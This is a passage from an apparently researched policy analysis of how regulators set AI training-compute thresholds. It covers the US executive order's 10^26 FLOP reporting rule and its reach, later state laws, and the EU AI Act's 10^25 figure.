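The official's reasoning makes most sense as a plan for early warning. The order covered planned training as well as finished models, and the Commerce Department's proposal would have required companies to report each quarter any training run above 10^26 FLOP planned for the next six months. Because the threshold was just above the existing models, the government would learn of the first larger model before it was trained, and companies would not have to report models already in public use.

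This is useful if new dangers are likely to appear first in larger models, which Scharre thought plausible. In the CNAS annotations, he called the security risks named in the order "somewhat speculative", but wrote that early signs of the relevant abilities in the best models suggested that future models could have them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a similar argument and gives the example of a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below the amount expected for GPT-5. That is a commentator's proposal, not evidence of what the administration intended.

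The early warning also depends on the next models being large enough. On Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, training compute had to grow almost fivefold to reach the threshold:

log₂(10^26 ÷ (2.1 × 10^25)) ≈ 2.25 doublings

Henshall cited Epoch's finding that training compute had been doubling every six months, while Scharre's annotations used a slower rate of roughly one doubling every ten months. At the faster rate, training compute would reach 10^26 FLOP about 13 or 14 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, or in spring 2024. At the slower rate, it would take about 22 or 23 months, close to the end of Biden's term in January 2025. The official's prediction was reasonable at either rate and common at the time. Scientific American also expected the rule to apply to the next version of GPT.

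But a trend across many models doesn't reliably predict how much compute a particular successor will use. A company could have trained a model with four times GPT-4's compute, about 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, without having to report it under the 10^26 rule. A whole generation of models could have made that jump without being reported. In fact, none of the 2024 models for which Epoch lists an estimate had even twice GPT-4's compute.

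In practice, developers also needed much larger clusters for a run of 10^26 operations, which would have taken about 15 months on the cluster that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Fist calculated that a cluster at the order's speed threshold could finish such a run in about 40 days if its chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed. He thought such a cluster had around three times the capacity that OpenAI had probably used for GPT-4. If OpenAI used 25,000 A100 chips, as a leak suggested, the threshold was about thirteen times the peak speed of GPT-4's cluster.

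Fist also estimated that such a cluster would have around 50,000 chips, half as many H100s as the chip's standard speed implies. He probably used the higher speed that Nvidia advertises for its sparsity mode, in which the chip skips some calculations. The Commerce Department's proposal specified speeds "without sparsity", which would have removed this ambiguity.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Henshall that the threshold might encourage companies to get similar performance from less compute, especially if they feared that reporting would expose trade secrets. Setting the threshold well above the compute used to train existing models makes this easier, because a developer can still improve on its last model without crossing it. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, thought the measure was already starting to become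 obsolete by September 2024. He told the Associated Press that it had emerged in "good faith", but that developers were doing more with smaller models.

A lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 would also have been above the best estimate for GPT-4, and a smaller increase in compute would have triggered a report. But the public estimates were uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 extends to 4.4 × 10^25, so the lower threshold might have covered GPT-4, which officials meant to leave out. A threshold of 10^26 left a comfortable margin. It was also the first power of ten above GPT-4's estimated compute, and a round number is a natural choice for a temporary rule. These reasons are inferred from the numbers, and the official, as Scharre reported the statement, mentioned neither the margin nor the rounding.

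### Cost and the small number of firms

The cost of training also kept small firms outside the rule, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a legal article, lists as an advantage of compute thresholds. California's bill went further by adding a second condition that required $100 million in spending. At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend that much.

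The Commerce Department relied on this effect in its analysis of small businesses. It counted at most 15 companies above its thresholds. In the Federal Register, it described them as "well-resourced technology companies" and noted that small organisations do not typically have access to so much computing power. It expected more companies to qualify as the technology advanced, but added that updates to the thresholds "may limit" the increase. The department evidently meant raising the thresholds, which would have kept the duty on a fairly small group. It did not claim that cost or the number of companies had determined the original figure.

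Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who also attended the briefing, thought the small number of developers was central to the policy. As she described it to Henshall, a few companies were telling the government that they didn't know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous, so the government was asking them for more information.

Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, saw a legal advantage as well. He considered using the Defense Production Act to force disclosure "very aggressive" and thought developers could challenge it in court. But he thought a challenge was unlikely because almost all the companies the rule could apply to were already working with the government voluntarily. A lower threshold might have reached companies with less reason to cooperate, although nobody in the administration is on record as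 choosing 10^26 to avoid lawsuits.

Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, rejected the assumption that only a handful of big companies would make the most capable models. His firm invests in start-ups and so had a stake in the issue, but his objection gets stronger over time because 10^26 operations cost less as chips improve, which puts a fixed threshold within reach of smaller companies. The administration's answer was that the Secretary of Commerce could change the number.

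## Did the American threshold bind anyone?

The main charge against the American threshold, that it bound almost no one, seems right for finished general-purpose models. On the best outside estimates, nobody had released one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. But the order also covered planned models, large computing clusters and biological models, and companies did report to the government under it. By then xAI had probably also passed 10^26 FLOP in training a model it had not yet released.

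### Finished models

The order was in force for 448 days. Gemini 1.0 Ultra has the largest central estimate of training compute of any model released before the revocation, at half the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI gives no number for o1, Sora or Veo 2, so outsiders can't completely rule out that one of them exceeded 10^26, but Epoch AI's reasons for listing them only support totals above 10^25.

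The Commerce Department had surveyed the industry but was hardly more definite. In its proposed reporting rule of September 2024, printed in the Federal Register, it put the number of companies above its thresholds at "between zero and 15". This range includes companies that exceed either the model threshold or the computing cluster threshold, so the number with a model above 10^26 FLOP could be smaller.

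By giving zero as its lower bound, the department publicly acknowledged that the thresholds might not apply to any company. This is odd, because it had sent out a compulsory survey seven months earlier. It may have chosen a wide range to protect the companies' answers, which the law required it to keep confidential, or it may not have been sure that any company qualified.

### Plans and unfinished models

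Section 4.2(a) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, also covered planned training, so the duty could bind a company long before it had a finished model.

Section 4.2(b), which set the threshold, applied the reporting duty to "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Taken literally, the past tense excludes planned models and models in training that have not yet crossed the threshold. But that reading would make the order's words about planned training almost pointless, and the Commerce Department didn't adopt it in its proposed rule, which covered planned runs too.

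The department first collected this information through a survey it issued on 26 January 2024. According to the Federal Register, the survey was mandatory and went to companies the department had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. It relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes Title VII from Title I, which contains the law's core power to compel companies.

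Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey at a Stanford University event on the day the department issued it. A news article carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review quotes her as saying that companies would have to "share with us every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety data. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that the administration had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems.

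These statements show that the government demanded information. The best evidence that it received any is the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), in which the department wrote that the companies "have notified" it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they had to train them on.

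Neither the department nor the White House named any of the companies that reported. The January news article mentioned OpenAI, Google and Amazon as companies whose projects the government would learn about, but it appeared before any of them could have answered the survey. The Defense Production Act also prohibits officials from publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. So the names and number of the companies that reported are not public.

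A company can only test a model that at least partly exists, so if no finished model was above 10^26, the red-team results must have come from models below the threshold or from larger ones still in training. Models below the threshold seem more likely for most of 2024. Raimondo had described the survey as covering every new large language model, without mentioning a threshold, and the department had chosen the recipients based on what they were developing or planned to develop. A company with one planned run above 10^26 might also have reported tests of its existing models.

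If so, the survey obtained more information than the threshold alone would have required. But it was limited. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran it, called it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). A pilot survey could still be "mandatory", since companies had to answer it even though the bureau had not yet set up a regular reporting system.

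The government could also learn about models below the threshold. By October 2024 the Commerce Department had signed agreements with two leading developers, and its AI Safety Institute had begun testing their major new models before release. These agreements were voluntary and didn't depend on the 10^26 threshold. Unlike the order's reporting duty, they gave officials direct access to the models.

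### Computing clusters

The order's cluster rule could bind an organisation that had never trained a model. It applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cloud company with a cluster that large would have had to report it, even if the company only rented out its chips.

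Companies were building clusters of about this size while the order was in force. In June 2024 Patel and Nishball reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, xAI, and Meta were racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 chips. The Commerce Department also confirmed in its anniversary statement that companies had reported large clusters, but it did not say how many or how fast they were.

The order left it unclear exactly which clusters counted. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit number format usually quoted for training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, like the one xAI used for Grok-3, therefore comes to:

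100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second

This is 1 percent below the threshold. But the H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which developers can also use in training, and at that speed about 50,500 chips are enough to reach the threshold. Neither the order nor the Commerce Department's proposal specified a number format, though the proposal did settle the similar question of sparsity. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could therefore argue that it was below the threshold, at least until it added about a thousand more chips.

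### Biological models

The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one, and it did cover existing models.

The clearest American case is ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024. The company reported training its largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, with about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times the biological threshold and about a hundredth of the general one. ESM3 also learned from protein structures and descriptions of what proteins do, but EvolutionaryScale would have had difficulty arguing that this put the model outside the rule, since the training data consisted of billions of proteins and the order only required the data to be "primarily" sequences.

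xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, was also above 10^23. It has 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on a trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

It is much less clear that the duty could have reached BioMap. The order referred to "companies", but the Commerce Department's proposed rule applied only to US persons, which included American companies, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. The rule would not have required a Chinese developer working in China to report.

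The proposed rule didn't cover biological models. Almost a year after the order set their threshold, the department was still planning to address them in a separate survey. Its public statements about the reports it received mention powerful models and large clusters but no biological models, so there is no public evidence that EvolutionaryScale or anyone else reported one.

### The rule that Commerce never finished

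The department wanted to replace its one-off survey with regular reports. Under the proposal in the Federal Register, the process would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, a company would email the department if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
2. The department would send questions about the training, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and any red-team results.
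3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven more for each round of follow-up questions.
4. If it had nothing new to report, it would confirm this every quarter, and could stop after seven quarters.

The department expected reporting to take companies about 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 companies in its upper estimate had reported, each would have spent about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. That is a small burden for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations. However, the reports would have contained sensitive information, and the department invited comments on how to store it.

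Comments were due by 11 October 2024. The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office about three months later, and it never did. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, along with many of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review what agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy.

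In January 2024, the White House announced a proposed rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the Biden administration didn't finish that one either.

So for companies the American threshold meant a compulsory survey, and the statements about it, but no permanent reporting system. Because of the survey, it is too strong to say that nobody had to report anything. But it is fair to say that the number itself bound almost no one, because no company is publicly known to have had to report a general-purpose model for using more than 10^26 FLOP in training.

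### Did the next generation cross 10^26?

In 2023, an official predicted that the next generation of models would likely exceed 10^26 FLOP, and this looked like a near-term prospect. According to the article in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a Congressional Research Service report suggested that 10^26 was only slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-4. The threshold was almost five times GPT-4's compute by Epoch AI's estimate.

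The table shows the models from 2025 for which Epoch AI gave a figure in its June 2025 list. Two are above the threshold.

| Model (developer) | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | ÷ 10^26 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | Feb 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | Chips and time |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Feb 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 0.34 | Training cost |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Feb 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 | Benchmark scores |
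| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | Apr 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.11 | Size and data |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | Previewed Apr 2025 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Size and data; still in training |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 0.50 | Comparison with earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | Comparison with earlier models |

Grok-3 is the strongest case of a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch's estimate of its training compute would have to be 4.6 times too high for the model to fall below the threshold, and Epoch had unusually good information about the cluster. xAI released Grok-3 on 17 February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the executive order.

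Grok-3's training dates suggest that it crossed 10^26 FLOP while the order was still in force, even though it was released after the order ended. In early January 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on X that the model had finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset before its developer refines it. If Epoch's total is right, the later stages would have to account for more than three-quarters of Grok-3's compute for the model to have been below 10^26 FLOP at that point. That is very unlikely for a model of this period.

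xAI had therefore almost certainly passed the threshold while the order was still in force. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about a month and 4.6 × 10^26 in about four and a half months. Under the order's duty to report planned training, the government should have heard about the run before it began. It isn't public whether the Commerce Department sent xAI its survey or whether xAI replied. Under the proposed rule, had it been in force, a quarterly notification would have been due on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation.

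It is much harder to tell whether GPT-4.5 crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Its estimated training compute is 36 percent below the threshold, but the estimate comes from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 1.6, the true figure would be above 10^26.

Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model released in the same month as GPT-4.5, from its scores because the method tends to give too high a figure for newer models. This suggests that the estimate for GPT-4.5 is also too high. But in its note on Claude Opus 4, Epoch groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model that might be comparable in scale, which would put it well above 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, so most of its training probably took place while the order was in force. Only OpenAI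 knows whether the run used enough compute to be reportable.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, well after the revocation. Epoch AI estimated its training compute mainly from the model's size relative to earlier Claude models. The central estimate is above the threshold, but the range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so Opus 4 could be on either side.

Two models from later in 2025 show how much developers' choices differed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July, slightly more than for Grok-3. Epoch concluded that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August, than for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, then GPT-5, the model many people meant by GPT-4's successor, was probably below the American threshold.

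Someone extrapolating from the growth rates cited in 2023 would not have predicted this. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. By then, a frontier model would have reached about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP if training compute had doubled every ten months, the slower of the two rates, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP if it had doubled every six months. Grok-3, by contrast, was ahead of both trends.

The official's prediction was right about xAI, uncertain for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and probably wrong for GPT-5. It also came true too late to matter much. The threshold was meant to give early warning of the next generation of models, but the order that set it ended as the first of those models was nearing release.

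### Export controls and the figure in federal rules

A week before the revocation, the Biden administration had used the same figure again in the AI Diffusion Rule, a Commerce Department export regulation that took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of certain closed-weight models, meaning models whose developers don't publish the parameters. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the criterion as more than 10^26 computational operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, this was only the initial figure.

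The executive order only required a company with a model above 10^26 FLOP to tell the government about it. The Diffusion Rule would have gone much further by requiring authorisation to send the model's weights abroad. Grok-3 would have been an early candidate for this requirement, since xAI kept its weights private at release.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so the control on model weights never operated in practice.

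The Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year later, although people often describe it as rescinded. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule, so it remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, partly because the government has five years to pursue export violations and could change its position.

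As of that decision, one federal rule still used the 10^26 figure, but the government was not enforcing it. The Trump administration's newer measures don't revive the reporting duty. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for "covered frontier models" under which companies can choose to submit models for government safety reviews (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). In August the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework's complete text (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026), which suggests that the government had not published it. A compute threshold in that text would not by itself oblige anyone to report, because participation is voluntary.

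The administration could put heavy pressure on a company without a threshold. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it would need a licence before any foreign person could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. S&P Global reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones. The Commerce Department partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. No company had faced anything comparable under Biden's order. Yet Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act. Biden had used that law to require companies to report, which Republicans had criticised as an overreach.

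### California and New York

The 10^26 figure now takes effect mainly through state law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024, but a year later he signed Wiener's Senate Bill 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, in almost the same words as Biden's order.

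California's law settles two matters that the order left open. The compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes after the original run. The law also covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so the duties apply even if the run isn't finished.

Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Much of what California requires is public, unlike the companies' confidential reports to the Commerce Department. Starting by 2027, a state agency must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model.

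New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, used the 10^26 threshold and also required that the computing power used for training cost more than $100 million. It also covered smaller models if a developer had trained them on a frontier model's outputs and spent more than $5 million on computing power to do so. This closed a gap that remains in the European Commission's guidelines, which don't count the parent model's compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it to bring it closer to California's law.

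## How did EU negotiators and the Commission justify 10^25?

The European Commission publicly justified the 10^25 FLOP threshold by saying that it captures the most advanced models, but it gave this explanation after the negotiators had already agreed on the figure. Ten days before the deal, their draft still set the threshold at 10^26, the same as in the American order. Neither that draft nor its replacement includes a reason for the change.

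### The starting positions

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, negotiated the AI Act with the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 applied its strict rules to high-risk uses of AI. It required little of companies that supplied pre-trained models beyond cooperating with the companies that built products on them, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written soon after the deal.

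The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That position extended some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems but left the details for later, and a developer could avoid these rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. By the time the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, ChatGPT had made the subject politically urgent, as Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* recounts. The Parliament wanted to require developers of all foundation models, then the usual name for large general-purpose models, to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

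Compute entered the debate late. By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing a compromise with common rules for all foundation models and extra rules for "very capable" models and for general-purpose systems "at scale". Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper from that month, describes and opposes the plan. The possible criteria for identifying these models and systems were compute, training data and the number of users, and Google rejected all three.

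Google argued against using compute as the measure because more compute reliably produces a better model only if the design, training algorithm and data stay the same. Developers keep changing all three, so a threshold would miss small but dangerous models. Google also said a threshold would treat two models trained with equal compute alike, even if only one had carefully checked data and continuous safety testing. Google wanted performance tests instead, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

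Google had an interest in the outcome, since it was about to announce Gemini. Its technical point is still fair, but it also admitted that there were no established tests for such models, so the negotiators could not simply have written its alternative into the law. The Act does, however, let the Commission use benchmarks to assess a model's capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption.

The bigger obstacle was political disagreement. On 1 December 2023, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre for foundation models at Stanford University, summarised the negotiating positions. The Parliament insisted on binding requirements. The Commission had proposed two tiers, as had Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated on its behalf. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency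 of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* confirms that these three governments did not support the Spanish approach less than a week before what might be the last round of talks.

France and Germany were worried about their own companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Genna (2024) writes in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that, until the end, the dispute could have brought down the whole law.

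The Stanford researchers also proposed a two-tier compromise, but their upper tier would depend on a model's demonstrated impact on society, such as the number of its users or of the applications built on it. The future AI Office, the Commission's new body for supervising such models, would choose the threshold, so the negotiators would not have had to agree on any number in December. The proposal's weakness is that nobody can count a model's users until after its release, as Google had pointed out, whereas a developer can calculate compute in advance.

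### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 28 November from the Spanish presidency to the member states' ambassadors, contains the earliest published draft with a compute figure. Under its compromise text, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (misprinted as "10~26") would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A model would also be presumed to have a significant impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Either presumption would have been enough to put the model in the systemic-risk category.

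A later leaked version is dated 6 December, the day the final talks began. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) describes itself as a revision of a Commission proposal. It uses the figure of 10^25 and differs from the earlier version in many other ways.

| | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
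| What counts | The "amount of compute" used for training | The "cumulative amount of compute" |
| Business users | 10,000 in the EU create a second presumption | No second presumption |
| Notifying the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the requirements | Also within two weeks of learning that the model will meet them |
| Changing the threshold | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |
| Model evaluation | Duty for all general-purpose models | Duty for systemic-risk models only |
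| Adversarial testing | No separate duty | Duty for systemic-risk models |
| Energy use | No duty to report it | Duty for systemic-risk models |

The second draft therefore moved duties from ordinary general-purpose models to the systemic-risk tier and lowered that tier's compute threshold by a factor of ten. The switch from implementing to delegated acts was a concession to the Parliament. The presidency had told the ambassadors that implementing acts involve member states more in decisions, but that it would have to concede some of them to get a deal.

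On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quoted a report by the news site Euractiv that negotiators had provisionally agreed on automatic classification above 10^25. The negotiators concluded the overall deal on 8 December, and the ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024 with the figure unchanged.

The negotiators had considered a much wider range of numbers. Citing The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that they debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. The two ends would have produced completely different laws:

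- At 10^21, the systemic-risk category would have included very ordinary models. The small language model that the Commission later used as an example in its guidelines, with 3.8 billion parameters, would have been 75 times over.
- At 10^24, it would probably have included PaLM 2, which was already Google's previous generation.
- At 10^26, it would not have automatically included any model then in existence, on the best outside estimates.

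So 10^25 was near the top of the range. Who argued for which number isn't public.

The first draft's 10^26 had two obvious precedents. President Biden had signed an executive order with that figure four weeks earlier, and a widely discussed July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI had used it as an example of a level above which a model might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Either could have been the source, though the presidency's note mentions neither. The legal analysis quotes the July paper and describes its relation to the lower European figure as unclear.

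### What people said about the figure in December 2023

The day after the deal, Bloomberg reported on an EU document it had seen. The article, which Fortune also published, is by Deutsch (2023), *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*. Unnamed experts told her that GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically meet the threshold. (The article gives the threshold in operations "per second", the same slip that the Associated Press later made about the American figure.)

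The experts' count was roughly right given what was public at the time. Inflection-2 was a borderline case, and Google had only just announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra. But if Epoch AI's later estimate for Gemini is even roughly correct, the count was already one model short when the article appeared.

Deutsch also reported that Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI, said early that Saturday that Mistral would probably not have to meet the controls on general-purpose AI for now, because it was still in the research and development phase.

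Her reason is odd, since Mistral had already released a model. Google's October paper mentions it, Mistral 7B, as an example of good performance from a small model. A much better argument was available from the compute threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP only after training on an enormous amount of text:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 7 billion) ≈ 240 trillion tokens

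This is about 15 times as much as Meta later used for Llama 3.1 405B, so Mistral 7B was far below the threshold. But a start-up's next model can be much larger than its last. Mistral released Mistral Large in February 2024, less than three months after Artigas spoke, and Epoch's central estimate puts that model slightly above 10^25 FLOP.

The research phase doesn't offer much protection under the final law either. The Act generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, but the duty to notify the Commission can apply even before training starts. Artigas may have been thinking of the 28 November draft, which expressly excluded research, development and prototyping before release from its definition of a general-purpose model. The definition in the 6 December draft no longer included that sentence.

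The Commission held a press conference on the Monday after the deal, 11 December. TechCrunch attended it, and Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* summarises TechCrunch's account. Two of the Commission's statements are hard to fit together:

- It had chosen the threshold so that it would include important generative AI models.
- There had been no discussion of whether the threshold applied to existing models.

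At face value, these seem contradictory. Choosing a threshold that includes the important models requires comparing it with the training compute of existing models, or at least with estimates of it. The Commission could hardly have known that 10^25 would include them without having GPT-4 or a similar model in mind.

A more charitable reading is that "applies to existing models" referred to the legal question of whether developers would have to bring models already on the market into line with the new rules. That question was separate from the choice of threshold, and the final law settled it by giving developers of older models until August 2027 to comply. On this reading, officials had used existing models to set the threshold but had not yet decided what the developers of those models would have to do. Techzine's summary of the spoken answer is second-hand and too short to show which meaning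 was intended.

The Commission also declined to say which companies the rules would cover. It said that companies were "best placed to make this assessment" and that nobody had written the rules with particular companies in mind. The first point is reasonable, because only developers know how much compute they use. The second is harder to accept without qualification, because the experts counted only one company with a model that met the threshold, and the press, which had followed the negotiations, knew which company it was.

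### Recital 111 and the moving definition

The Act's own explanation is in recital 111, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. The reasoning goes in steps:

1. Systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.
2. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".
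3. A model's full capabilities may become clear only after its release, when people start using it.
4. At the time the law entered into force, cumulative training compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities.
5. The law should therefore set an initial compute threshold, and a model that meets it should be presumed to pose systemic risk.

This justifies having a compute threshold, but not setting it at 10^25. The same five steps would lead equally well to 10^24 or 10^26. The recital doesn't mention the number, which appears only in Article 51(2).

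The definition in the second step ties the law to the frontier by comparing a model with the best ones available, rather than listing dangerous capabilities or setting a required test score. The negotiators had settled on this comparison early, since the draft of 28 November contains the same definition, word for word, next to a threshold of 10^26.

Under a relative definition, a model can stop qualifying without changing. A model that is the best in the world when released has high-impact capabilities by definition. If much better models exist three years later, it no longer fits the definition, even though it can do everything it could do before.

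The compute threshold, by contrast, stays at 10^25 FLOP until somebody changes it. An old model above the threshold would still be presumed to match the best models unless its provider proved otherwise. Better training methods cause the opposite error, because a new model could match the best ones with less than 10^25 FLOP and escape the presumption, though the Commission could still designate it individually.

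Recital 111 of the AI Act calls the threshold "initial" and says the Commission should adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement it with benchmarks. The law therefore calibrates the threshold to the frontier by design, as critics have inferred from the number.

Under the recital, future thresholds and benchmarks should also be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Even Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter, so 10^25 seems unlikely to meet that standard without other measures.

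*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also criticizes the law's definitions as tautological. The law defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, and systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. Neither definition specifies what a model would have to be able to do. The paper found that most of the risks OpenAI had described for GPT-4, such as disinformation, bias and help with weapons, had already appeared in smaller models, so it isn't obvious which of them would count as specific to the most advanced ones. The paper predicted that this ambiguity would encourage providers to contest their classification.

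The negotiators seem to have been working in a hurry. Recital 111 still states that a model should be considered a systemic risk if it has a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". That phrase matches a separate criterion in the draft of 28 November, which the negotiators had removed by the draft of 6 December. The later draft still refers to "points a) and b)", as if the old point b) were there. Since whole criteria were being dropped in the last week without the rest of the text being fully updated, it is less surprising that nobody wrote down a reason for choosing 10^25.

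### The Commission's questions and answers

After the Act entered into force, the European Commission published questions and answers on general-purpose models, which it revised several times. In the late 2024 edition, a copy of which is still available on an Italian banking-law website, the Commission wrote that the Act "initially lays down" a threshold of 10^25 FLOP "to capture the most advanced models".

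The spring 2025 edition, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, dropped the word "initially" from this passage and explained "the most advanced models" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models so far. That explanation brings the answer closer to the legal definition. Dropping "initially" probably means little, because both editions explain that the Commission can update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models".

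Neither edition names GPT-4, Gemini or any other model. Both state only that a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk. The documents therefore confirm that the Commission was targeting frontier models, but not which models it used to identify the frontier.

Both editions also state that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, citing 2024 research by Epoch AI. That cost is well above Heim and Koessler's optimistic figure of $7 million.

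The cost of training helps to explain why so few companies are in the category. These cost figures can't be the original reason for the threshold, because they were published after the negotiators had chosen it. The negotiators may have had rougher figures in 2023, but the two drafts don't contain any. The draft of 28 November lists the cost of training among the criteria for designating a model individually, so they had considered cost as a sign of a model's importance.

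In the late 2024 edition, the European Commission gave four examples of risks: weapons development, loss of control over autonomous models, harmful discrimination, and disinformation at scale. The 2025 edition kept only the first two. The threshold was 10^25 in both, which suggests that the Commission had not derived it from any particular list of risks.

### Why 10^25 and not 10^26?

No official has publicly explained why the negotiators preferred the lower number. The drafts do allow some reasonable guesses.

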